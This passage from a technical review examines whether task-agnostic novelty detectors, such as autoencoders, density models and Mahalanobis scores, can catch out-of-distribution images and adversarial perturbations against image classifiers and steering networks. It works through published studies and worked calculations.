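Their experiments suggest that this partly happens in real networks. One detector used the top-class probability of a network trained on images of colon tissue. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 38% of handwritten digits. The researchers then built a detector from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that they left unchanged. This detector scores an image by the distance between its DINOv2 features and those of the nearest training images, and it accepted none of the digits.

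Across ten datasets, from satellite photographs to playing cards, the DINOv2 detector missed 0.9% of images from other domains, while detectors that used a network trained for the task missed 16% to 48%. This is strong evidence for task-agnostic detection, because the same DINOv2 network, unchanged and unconnected to the deployed networks, did better on every task.

The same detector did poorly on unseen classes within a domain, such as satellite images of forests when the training images showed only towns and factories. It missed 79.7% of these images, while the detectors that used the task's network missed 60% to 75%. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports a similar gap for a general-purpose network used alone, which missed about 1% of images from other domains and 81% of those from unseen classes.

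In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) explain this weakness with an argument that mirrors the first theorem. A detector that learns without labels keeps only the information needed for its own training task, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. If the label depends on information independent of that, the detector can't detect a new label.

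They tested this on photographs of faces, leaving some expressions out of the training set. One detector masked parts of each face and filled them in with a generative model. It reached an AUROC of about 0.55 for the unseen expressions, while the top-class probability of a network trained on labelled expressions reached 0.71. On car models the figures were at most 0.54 and 0.69. Neither method worked well, but the one without labels was close to guessing.

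The two theorems suggest opposite weaknesses in the running example. The steering network may ignore the features that identify a picture as a kitchen. An autoencoder may be barely sensitive to the position of a thin lane marking, which covers few pixels but determines the steering angle.

### Why a density is not the probability of being foreign

A task-agnostic detector could also use the probability density $p(x)$, which is higher where training images are more common. In 1994, Bishop proposed rejecting low-density inputs, and some modern generative models can compute a density for any image.

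Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that these densities can be badly misleading. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, but it gave a higher density to photographs of house numbers. Researchers usually report density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means the density of a typical house number was about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other kinds of generative model, including a VAE, also gave the house numbers a higher density.

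The explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues offer is that the house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of the training images and $q$ that of the foreign ones, with the same mean $x_0$ and covariances $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and $\Sigma_q$. Then, approximately,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

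The left side is the foreign images' average log-density minus the training images'. On the right, $\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)$ is the curvature of the log-density at the mean, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of the matrix. In one dimension, with a standard normal $p$, the curvature is −1. If the training data have a variance of 1 and the foreign data a variance of 0.25, the difference is ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.375. The foreign data have a higher average log-density because they lie closer to the peak.

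The formula is a rough approximation, but it fits other results. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their density, and images of a single colour had the highest density. The Yale group's autoencoder had a similar problem with the visually simple indoor track.

Even a perfect density model would not solve the problem, because $p(x)$ doesn't say how common an input is among foreign images. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is foreign, Bayes' rule gives

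$$P(\mathrm{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}$$

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with single-number inputs drawn from two normal distributions, both with variance 1. Familiar inputs have mean 0 and foreign inputs have mean 2. The points −2 and 2 have the same density among familiar inputs, 0.054, so a detector based on $p(x)$ gives them the same score. But the ratio of foreign to familiar density, $q(x)/p(x)$, equals $e^{2x-2}$, which is 0.0025 at −2 and 7.4 at 2. If half of all inputs are foreign, the probability of being foreign is about 0.2% for an input at −2 and 88% for one at 2.

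Using the exact density of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.855. Treating larger numbers as more suspicious gives 0.921, the best possible. Li and colleagues point out that a model of the familiar data with its mean moved towards minus infinity would achieve this, since its density falls steadily as $x$ rises. Such a model would detect these foreign inputs well even though it would describe the familiar data terribly. If the foreign inputs had a mean of −2 instead, its AUROC would be 0.079, so this approach requires knowing where foreign inputs will fall.

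Density also depends on how the numbers are recorded. Storing brightness on a different scale stretches some ranges and squeezes others, so it can change which of two images has the higher density. The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ stays the same because rescaling multiplies both densities at $x$ by the same factor.

Reconstruction doesn't avoid the problem either. Li and colleagues added noise to close-up photographs of textures, and a modern image generator trained on ImageNet often rebuilt the photographs accurately, although it had never trained on them.

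*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several of the many corrections researchers have proposed, such as comparing two likelihoods, adjusting for the image's complexity, and checking whether a density is typical instead of high. Whether a point is typical depends on what one measures. Compared with samples from a normal distribution with thousands of dimensions, a point at the origin has a very unusual length but a typical average coordinate. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still describes likelihood as unreliable for this purpose and instead tests the noise that a generative model associates with an image.

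For an attack, $q(x)$ would be the distribution of attacked images. Gong and colleagues' detector, which saw only the photograph, in effect learned to estimate $P(\mathrm{OOD} \mid x)$ from FGSM examples, and it failed on weaker versions of that attack. A task-agnostic detector can learn what a particular attack looks like, but it then loses the advantage of needing no attack examples.

### Foreign images and wrong predictions

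Supporters of task-aware detection can reply that these tests measure whether a detector can tell that an image is foreign, not whether it can tell that the prediction is wrong. For example, many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and networks are less certain about them. Li and colleagues count this against confidence scores, which separated such photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. But it is sensible for a detector meant to catch errors to treat an ambiguous photograph as suspect.

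The reply doesn't apply to the dogs, because a network that can answer only "airplane", "cat" or "truck" is wrong about every dog. Each dog the detector misses is therefore also an undetected error.

Some task-aware scores also measure how foreign an image is more than whether the network has misclassified it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks and checked how well they separated foreign images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified. The top-class probability did much worse on this than on the usual test. NNGuide and GRAM, which use richer information from the features, did almost as well as on the usual test. They are therefore better at recognising foreign images, but probably worse at catching errors on familiar ones, because they score the misclassified images as familiar.

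The reply is stronger for attacks. The network in the dog example ignores whatever distinguishes a dog from a cat, so a dog can leave its features looking normal. An attack has to change something the network uses in order to change the prediction. In the running example, the ten activations in the last hidden layer must change for the steering angle to move from 0 to 26 degrees. A detector that uses those activations therefore receives some trace of the attack, though a real bend may produce exactly the same activations.

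## Why a perturbation can change the prediction but hardly change a novelty score

Chen and colleagues attribute the overlap between their autoencoders' scores for attacked and clean road images to the autoencoders' lack of information about the task. But the choice of score, mean squared reconstruction error, could also explain the overlap, since another score computed from the same attacked image might have risen. An engineer has to connect the detector to the network if the first explanation is right, whereas a different formula could be enough if the second is. A steering model simple enough to work out by hand helps to separate these explanations.

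### A steering model with 9,600 weights

Suppose the steering angle is just a weighted sum of the 9,600 pixels:

$$p(x) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{9600} w_k\, x[k]$$

Every weight $w_k$ is either +2.7 or −2.7 degrees per unit of brightness, so turning one pixel from black to white changes the angle by 2.7 degrees. To increase the angle, an FGSM step of $\epsilon = 0.001$ brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. Each of these changes raises the angle slightly, and together they raise it by 9,600 × 2.7 × 0.001, or about 26 degrees, as in the Yale example.

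If every pixel instead changes by 0.001 with a random sign, each contributes +0.0027 or −0.0027 degrees with equal chance. The contributions are independent, so their variances add up to 9,600 × 0.0027², and the typical change in the angle is the square root of that, about 0.26 degrees. The attack changes the angle about 98 times as much, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels. Both changes are the same size, 0.001 per pixel. They differ only in how well their signs match the weights, which a detector can't check without having the weights.

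Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They also showed that random noise has little in common with an attack. A network trained on ordinary digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training on digits with random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ lowered this only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM images lowered it to 17.9%.

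Since the ratio grows with the number of pixels, higher resolution should help the attacker. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this by shrinking the same photographs to different sizes. Across various network designs, attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate at higher resolutions. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the design of the networks.

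Real networks are not linear, even over such short distances. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight line between an image and its FGSM version crosses many regions in which the network follows different linear formulas, which directly challenges the linear explanation. The factor of 98 therefore illustrates how small changes add up, but it is not a prediction for the Yale network.

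### The same change in the reconstruction error

A linear autoencoder with a 16-number code keeps the part of the image that lies along 16 directions and discards the rest, which is called the residual. The mean squared error is the average of the residual's squared pixel values. If the residual is typically 0.05 per pixel, the error is 0.0025.

The attack adds to the residual only the part of the perturbation that the autoencoder discards, which can't be larger than the whole perturbation. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a typical residual of 0.05 therefore grows to at most 0.051, and the mean squared error rises by at most about 4%, since (0.051/0.05)² is about 1.04.

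That worst case requires the perturbation to have the same pattern as the residual. An FGSM perturbation follows the steering weights, and there is no particular reason to expect those to resemble the residual. If the perturbation and the residual are uncorrelated, their squares add. The error then rises by 0.04%, from 0.0025 to 0.002501, while the steering angle changes by 26 degrees.

For a typical residual $r$, the relative rise is

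$$\left(\frac{\epsilon}{r}\right)^2 \text{ if uncorrelated}, \qquad \frac{2\epsilon}{r} + \left(\frac{\epsilon}{r}\right)^2 \text{ at most}$$

At $\epsilon = 0.02$, the value Chen and colleagues used in training, an uncorrelated perturbation raises the error by 16%. Whether a detector flags the attacked image depends on how much the error varies among clean images. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, the 99th-percentile threshold is 47% above the mean. About 6% of images attacked at $\epsilon = 0.02$ then exceed the threshold, compared with 1% of clean images. At $\epsilon = 0.001$ the share stays at 1%. At $\epsilon = 0.05$ the error doubles on average, and the detector flags more than 99% of attacked images.

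So this detector misses small attacks and catches large ones, although it ignores the task in both cases. With a more accurate autoencoder, it would also catch smaller attacks. If the autoencoder's typical residual were 0.005 instead of 0.05, an uncorrelated attack at $\epsilon = 0.02$ would multiply the error by 17.

A nonlinear autoencoder can behave differently, because a small change in the input may also move the reconstruction. If the reconstruction moves no further than the input, the residual changes by at most 0.002 at $\epsilon = 0.001$, and the error rises by at most about 8%. The error could rise more if the autoencoder amplifies the change.

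One way to get such a reaction is to give the decoder information from the network. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attached a decoder to a classifier of handwritten digits and gave it the classifier's scores for each digit. The decoder reconstructed attacked images worse than clean ones, and the reconstruction error separated the two with an AUROC of 0.962. This task-aware detector worked well, but the paper gives no result for the same decoder without the scores, so it's unclear how much they helped.

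### A task-agnostic score that rises sharply

Reconstruction error gives a deviation of 0.001 the same weight in every direction. But natural images vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others, such as certain fine checkerboard patterns. A deviation that is ordinary in brightness may therefore be unusual in one of those patterns.

Take 1,000 perpendicular directions $u_i$ in which natural images have a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of only 0.002. With $\mu$ as the average training image, an engineer can divide each deviation by its natural standard deviation and add up the squares:

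$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \left(\frac{u_i^\top (x-\mu)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

$S$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues applied to a network's features, but here it uses only pixels and is task-agnostic. If the deviations of natural images are independent and normally distributed, $S$ has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2{,}000}$, about 45.

An FGSM step of 0.001 spread evenly over all 9,600 directions moves the image by 0.001 in each of these 1,000, or half a natural standard deviation. That shift is too small to detect in any one direction. But if the signs are unrelated to the image's own deviations, each direction adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the score on average, so the total rises by 250, or about 5.6 natural standard deviations. A threshold with a 1% false alarm rate on in-distribution images would catch more than 99% of the attacked ones. The reconstruction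 error of the same images rises by 0.04%.

Ignoring the task therefore makes a detector less sensitive to small attacks, but doesn't by itself prevent it from detecting them. In the linear model, a detector that had the steering weights could calculate the FGSM pattern and measure how far the image had moved along it, instead of adding up all deviations. With the best weighting of the 1,000 directions, the attack would shift that measurement by $\sqrt{250}$, or about 16 natural standard deviations. An attack one-fifth as large would still move the angle by about 5 degrees. It would shift the task-aware measurement by 3.2 standard deviations, but the task-agnostic score by only 0.2.

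A harmless change can also raise the task-agnostic score as much as a harmful one. A perturbation with random signs would raise it by the same 250 on average while moving the steering angle by only 0.26 degrees.

### Why an attack might show up in the quiet directions

The example depends on the network staying sensitive to directions in which natural images hardly vary. Training puts little pressure on the network to lose this sensitivity, because it has little effect on predictions for natural images. In the linear model, a sensitivity of 2.7 degrees per unit along each of the 1,000 quiet directions adds only about 0.17 degrees of natural variation to the steering angle. But an attacker who moves the image by 0.001 along each of them, with the right signs, changes the angle by 2.7 degrees.

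Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that linear behaviour isn't enough to produce adversarial examples in classifiers, because the boundary between two classes must also lie close to the data. The boundary can tilt towards the data without making the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

There is evidence that photographs barely vary in some directions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how CIFAR-10 images vary and found directions with a variance below one millionth. The standard deviation in those directions is therefore below 0.001, less than half the 0.002 assumed in the example.

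Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a very similar score on real images in 2016. They found the directions in which training images vary, ranked them from highest variance to lowest, and divided each image's coefficient along each direction by that direction's standard deviation. Their score was the variance of the resulting coefficients along the lowest-variance directions, which for CIFAR-10 were those from the 2,500th onwards out of 3,072. It separated FGSM images from clean ones perfectly on three datasets, and every FGSM image scored more than ten standard deviations above the average for clean images.

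Their FGSM step was 10/255, or about 0.04, forty times the step in the Yale example. An attack that took repeated steps of 1/255 was harder to detect, with AUROCs of about 0.93 on the two sets of photographs. The result for handwritten digits, where some FGSM scores were more than 10 billion standard deviations out, is probably a poor guide to road images. Many pixels at the edge of a digit image are always black, so any change there is enormous relative to natural variation.

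The calculation for road images also makes the attack look easier to detect than it would be with a real camera, whose sensor noise varies from one frame to the next, for instance when the light fades. If the noise level in the quiet directions varied by 10% between frames, $S$ would vary by about 20%, or 200 points, and a rise of 250 would be only about 1.2 standard deviations. If sensor noise gave all 9,600 directions a standard deviation of at least 0.01, there would be no quiet directions left, and the attack would shift the score over all of them by less than 0.7 standard deviations.

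Standardising does not help with every kind of novelty, and a score that is good at detecting fine noise may be a poor choice for detecting an unfamiliar scene, such as a kitchen. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a test on the features of an ImageNet classifier. A model that captured how strongly those features vary in each direction fitted the familiar images best, but detection of unfamiliar images improved steadily as the researchers replaced this information with equal variances.

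Density models can react to small perturbations for a similar reason, although Nalisnick and colleagues found that they can badly misjudge images unlike their training data. PixelCNN, for example, predicts each pixel from the ones before it, so it can assign a low probability to a slight deviation in a smooth patch of sky. *PixelDefend* (2017) reports that this model was highly sensitive to small changes from many kinds of attack. The model was much better at detecting changes that lowered an image's probability than changes that raised it. The score $S$ has the same weakness, since it falls when a perturbation moves an image towards the average. An attacker who knows the score can exploit this kind of weakness, as *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) showed for a density model and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019)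 notes for Hendrycks and Gimpel's score.

### How far ordinary attacks leave the data

Researchers often picture natural images as a thin, curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible pixel values. Moving along the surface turns one plausible image into another, and moving off it produces an image that no camera would record. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether attacks leave this surface. Nobody knows its exact shape for photographs, so they built a dataset for which they did know it by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts.

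They attacked a classifier with small pixel changes, then searched for the image closest to each attacked one among those their procedure could generate. This was almost always the original letter. The attacked image was therefore about as far from the surface formed by these possible images as the perturbation was large, so the attack had left the surface almost at a right angle. They found the same for handwritten characters, although there they had to approximate the surface from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

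On the artificial letters, a detector with an exact description of the surface could catch these attacks at any size without any information about the classifier. A clean letter would have a residual of zero, so even a tiny perturbation would stand out. The autoencoder fails because it only approximates the surface, and its typical residual of 0.05 is fifty times the size of the attack.

Salvatore and colleagues reach a compatible picture from the network's side. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence, and estimated its effective number of dimensions as

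$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. Ten directions with equal variance and none elsewhere give $d = 10$. For a CIFAR-10 class, natural images had a $d$ of about 10, while the images that a standard network accepted had a $d$ of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Nearly all of those images look like noise to a person.

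A set that extends in so many directions passes close to almost every image. In a simplified model that treats the set as an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. A picture of a dog therefore has a "cat" image nearby, but usually in a direction in which natural images don't vary. The estimate of 3,060 dimensions depends on the sampling method, which starts from random noise and stops as soon as the network is confident, so the samples stay close to noise.

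Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions, $d$, was lower in those that resisted attacks better. It fell to about 250 for the most robust ones, and some images sampled from their smallest classes were recognisable horses, dogs and deer. This may be a problem for task-agnostic detectors. As networks stop responding to noise-like changes, an attacker has to use changes that look more like natural variation, and those should be harder to notice from the image alone.

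### When the network errs on ordinary inputs

Even a perfect model of the data can't be used to detect an adversarial input that is an ordinary member of the data distribution. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, gave an example with two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer one 1.3, and the network classifies points by which sphere they lie on. Points are spread evenly over each sphere, so no point on the inner sphere is more typical than another.

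After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors by following the network's gradient and returning to the same sphere after every step. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

Each of these misclassified points has the same density as the correctly classified points on its sphere, so a task-agnostic detector based on density, however accurate, would give them all the same score.

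Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors on a sphere can't stay far away from typical points. For a network that misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With 1% errors and 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. The errors are furthest from other points when they form a single cap around one pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a small cap has to reach almost that far, and most points are near its edge.

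"Adversarial Spheres" concludes that, on its dataset of two concentric spheres, nothing distinguishes adversarial examples as a class from other errors, so a detector has no sign of tampering to look for. The paper doubts that this carries over to photographs. For handwritten digits, it constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 6.59. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, that distance was only 1.3, so the geometry of digit images doesn't explain why the network's errors are so close.

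Other theorems imply that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions for almost any classifier, but they assume that each class spreads smoothly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a share of this space that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so the theorems can fail to guarantee adversarial examples for real images. Real images may therefore lack the property that makes detection hopeless on the spheres.

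Madan and colleagues showed with rendered objects that errors on the data distribution exist for more realistic images. Stutz and colleagues searched for such errors by changing the settings that generate an image, such as a letter's rotation, instead of its pixels. For handwritten digits and clothes, they approximated this with a generative model. The resulting changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. They were significantly harder to find than ordinary attacks and usually altered the pixels more.

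These errors became rarer as the classifier trained on more images and its ordinary test error fell, but its vulnerability to pixel attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples on the data distribution are generalisation errors found by deliberate search. For the steering network, the equivalent would be a realistic road image in which a particular combination of bend, shadow and tar strip causes a steering error.

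Image generators make such a search easier. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which produces a picture by gradually removing noise, and guides each step towards images that the target network gets wrong. The method does not limit how much any pixel may change. Its images are meant to look natural, but the guidance moves them away from what the generator would normally produce, so some may still be improbable under a good model of the data.

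For errors that are spread among ordinary inputs, simple counting limits every detector. Suppose the steering network gets 500 of 10,000 natural frames wrong, and the detector may raise an alarm on 100 of the 10,000. Even if every alarm is correct, it catches 100 of the 500 errors:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{error}) \le \frac{P(\text{alarm})}{P(\text{error})} = \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 20\%$$

A score unrelated to the errors does far worse. It flags errors no more often than other inputs, so it catches 1% of them, or about five. A task-agnostic score can catch more if the network errs more often on rare inputs, which is likely on real roads but impossible on the spheres. Information about where this network fails could in principle raise the share of errors caught to at most 20%.

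The limit comes from counting alarms on all natural inputs, as the 99th-percentile rule does when the engineer applies it to such images. If only alarms on correctly predicted frames counted as false, a perfect detector could flag all 500 errors with no false alarms. Under the 99th-percentile rule, an attacker who can choose among natural-looking errors would pick from the 400 or more that raise no alarm.

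By contrast, if images like the attacked road image almost never occur naturally, a detector can flag every one of them without using up its 100 alarms, provided its score is sensitive to such a small change.

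## Whether task-agnostic detectors miss attacks in other studies

The Yale group's autoencoders gave attacked and clean road images largely overlapping scores. Whether other task-agnostic detectors fail in the same way depends mostly on what the attacker changes. Black lines painted across a lane alter the image far more than a shift of a few grey levels. Faulty training can also make a network steer badly without any change to the image.

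### Lines painted on the road

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested two task-agnostic detectors on an attack that paints two black lines on the road. At the right position and angle, the lines can lead a driving network off course. The network drove in a simulator and had learned to steer, accelerate and brake from camera images, using 14 hours of human driving.

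One detector was a VAE, separate from the driving network. It was the forerunner of the combined network for emergency braking that Cai and Koutsoukos later built with Li. The other was a deep support vector data description (SVDD), a network that learns to map every training image to a point close to a fixed centre $c$. If $\phi(x)$ is the point for image $x$, the novelty score is

$$\|\phi(x) - c\|^2$$

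so this detector doesn't reconstruct anything. Both used conformal prediction to turn scores into p-values, and raised an alarm only when many p-values were small.

The researchers trained the detectors on 506 images of ordinary driving in clear and cloudy weather and calibrated them on another 127. They then ran 105 episodes at a right-hand corner, each with the lines in a different place. The car crashed in 69 episodes. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105, although the lines were designed to target only the driving network.

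This is a clear counterexample to the claim that task-agnostic detectors miss attacks in general. But the car didn't crash in the other 36 episodes, so about a third of the alarms were unnecessary if the aim was to predict crashes. Cai and Koutsoukos do not resolve whether anyone can tell the harmful lines from the harmless ones using the images alone.

They also give no false alarm rate for unpainted corners. In a separate test with emergency braking, the same kinds of detector raised at most two false alarms in 108 ordinary drives, so they probably weren't reacting to everything. But the VAE's score rose briefly when the car passed a speed limit sign, which the VAE reconstructed badly. A detector that sensitive might also react to skid marks or fresh tar. A useful control would have been to paint lines that don't affect the steering and count the alarms.

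### Small perturbations of driving images

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used attacks closer to the Yale ones in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*. They attacked three steering networks trained on Udacity road images and counted an attack as successful if it moved the predicted angle by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Repeated FGSM with ε = 0.01 succeeded on 16% to 59% of images, depending on the network. This suggests that the Yale group's 26-degree example, which used a tenth of that ε, was unusual. The other four attacks succeeded on 91% to 100% of images. Two found a perturbation by optimisation, and two produced one with a generative network, AdvGAN. One attack of each kind made a single "universal" pattern that the attacker could add to any road image.

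Deng and colleagues tried four defences, none of which was a novelty detector that uses only the image. Two retrained the steering network to make it harder to fool. A third monitored the car's graphics processor, since malware that computes an attack on board uses extra memory and time. Repeated FGSM delayed each prediction by 0.04 to 0.06 seconds, and optimising a perturbation for each image delayed it by 0.10 to 0.24 seconds. The universal patterns, which an attacker can compute in advance, caused almost no delay.

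The remaining defence, feature squeezing, removes fine detail from the image and checks whether the steering angle changes. One version reduces each colour to 16 levels, and another replaces each pixel with the median of a 2×2 patch. If an attack depends on fine detail, the squeezed image should produce a different angle from the original. The attacks were not designed to evade feature squeezing. With an alarm threshold of 0.05 on the steering scale, it caught 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean images. At 0.01, it caught nearly all attacks but flagged 40% of clean images.

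Feature squeezing is task-aware because it compares the network's predictions. It worked moderately well in this study, but the study included no task-agnostic detector for comparison. An autoencoder would have been easy to add, though it is hard to guess how well it would have done. AdvGAN could change pixels by as much as 0.3, fifteen times the ε in the Yale group's training. Changes that large should clearly raise the reconstruction error, but the perturbations partly resembled lane markings, which an autoencoder trained on roads might reconstruct well.

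The study also suggests that a monitor might not need access to the deployed network's internals. Images that fooled one steering network fooled another only about 4% of the time on average. The rate was 30% for one of the 18 combinations and below 10% for the rest. A second steering network would therefore usually output a reasonable angle for an attacked image, so a monitor could raise an alarm when the two networks' outputs disagree. Deng and colleagues didn't try this.

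### Small perturbations of photographs

There is direct evidence on CIFAR-10 that a task-agnostic score can react to small perturbations. *PixelDefend* trained the density model PixelCNN on clean images, then measured the density it assigned to images that attacks on a ResNet had altered by at most 8 of 255 levels per pixel. PixelCNN used no information about the ResNet or the attacks.

The paper turned each image's density into a p-value by ranking it among the densities of the training images, much as conformal prediction does, so an unusually improbable image gets a p-value near 0. Clean test images had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. FGSM and repeated FGSM shifted the p-values strongly towards 0. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which are designed to find smaller changes, shifted them less, but still markedly. The paper shows these results as curves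 and histograms and doesn't report the share of attacks caught at a given false alarm rate.

PixelCNN also gave a low density to images with random noise of up to 8 levels. This noise lowered the ResNet's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, whereas FGSM lowered it to 15% and repeated FGSM to 0%. An alarm on a noisy image would therefore usually be a false alarm by the out-of-model-scope standard. *PixelDefend* defends the approach by arguing that security calls for the pessimistic assumption that a classifier is unreliable on anything outside its training distribution. It adds that a detector based on the classifier's own uncertainty could share the weaknesses that an attacker exploits.

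*PixelDefend* is best known for proposing to repair images as well as flag them, by moving each one to a nearby image of higher density before classification. A few months later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) attacked the repair step and the classifier together and reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% that *PixelDefend* had reported. That result discredits the repair step but doesn't test how well the density score detects adversarial images.

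Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested a task-agnostic detector in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* and found attacks that it missed. Their model, a version of Glow, learns a separate density for each class. It assigns an image to the class with the highest density, and flags the image if the total density over all classes is too low.

They limited each perturbation on CIFAR-10 to a total length of 33/255, or about 0.6 of a grey level per colour value if spread evenly. An FGSM step of 8 levels is about 13 times as long. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled one version of the model on 97% of images, but the detector caught nearly all the attacked images. The boundary attack, which uses no gradients, fooled both versions on every image, and the detector missed 67% of the attacked images in one version and 72% in the other. Neither attack was designed to evade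 the detector.

The two attacks had the same size limit, so size alone can't explain the difference. The boundary attack starts from an image that the classifier labels wrongly and moves it towards the original, keeping it just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Fetaya and colleagues found that blends of two photographs from different classes had a higher density than the photographs, while blends of handwritten digits had a much lower density than real digits. They suggest this is why a boundary attack that also targeted the detector succeeded on every photograph and on none of the digits.

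Nalisnick and colleagues found that density models assign higher density to low-variance images. The result for photographs fits this finding, since an equal blend of two unrelated images has only about half their variance. A small step towards another photograph may therefore leave the density unchanged or raise it, whereas fine noise lowers it.

### How little a class label adds to a density

Fetaya and colleagues' detector isn't strictly task-agnostic, because the same model also classifies the images, but class information barely affects its score. The model needs roughly 11,000 bits to describe a CIFAR-10 image. If the density for the right class is only about 20 bits higher than for each of the other nine, the model is 99.999% sure of that class, and the scores of ordinary images differ from each other by far more than 20 bits.

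As a result, even a model that classifies a picture of a cat correctly with great confidence doesn't score it as an outlier when it is labelled "dog". The researchers plotted the densities of test images under the right class and under the most likely wrong one, and the two histograms were nearly the same. Adding task information to a detector therefore helps little if the score depends almost entirely on other details of the picture. The Yale detector avoids this problem by estimating only the steering error.

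Fetaya and colleagues also proved that a density model can't guarantee detection even when it is almost exactly right. In their example, nearly all class 0 inputs lie in a thin shell around a ball of radius 1, and nearly all class 1 inputs lie much further out. Suppose the inputs have 3,072 dimensions, the shell is 0.01 thick, and the ball contains one in a million class 0 inputs and one in a billion class 1 inputs. A point in the ball then almost certainly belongs to class 0.

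The model's only mistake is to spread class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell. In so many dimensions, the shell has about 20 trillion times the volume of the ball, so the model places almost none of class 0 in the ball and confidently assigns every point there to class 1. Class 0 makes up half of all inputs, and an attacker can change the model's answer for almost any of them by moving the input inward by at most 0.01. The density rises along the way, so a detector that flags low densities does not flag the moved input.

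The example is a weaker objection to detectors that also flag unusually high densities. With these numbers, the model's density in the ball is about 19,000 times that in the shell, so such a detector could flag inputs in the ball. The proof still shows that a nearly perfect fit to the data isn't enough to make a low-density alarm reliable.

### Driving failures without an attacker

Unlike the attack studies above, several studies compare task-agnostic and task-aware detectors on the same drives. These comparisons cover driving failures caused by bad weather or faulty training, but no adversarial attacks.

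The task-agnostic detector in these comparisons is SelfOracle, the autoencoder for front-camera images. It predicted 77% of failures with a false alarm rate of 4.6% in normal conditions, according to the detailed results of Stocco, Calzana and their co-authors, not the 1% given in their introduction. At a stricter threshold, it predicted 56% of failures with a false alarm rate of 0.2%.

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) builds a task-aware alternative from attention maps, a kind of saliency map. It computes how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle, and averages the result over 20 noisy copies of the image. One version of its score measures how much the map changes between consecutive frames, on the theory that a network's attention shifts often when its predictions are uncertain.

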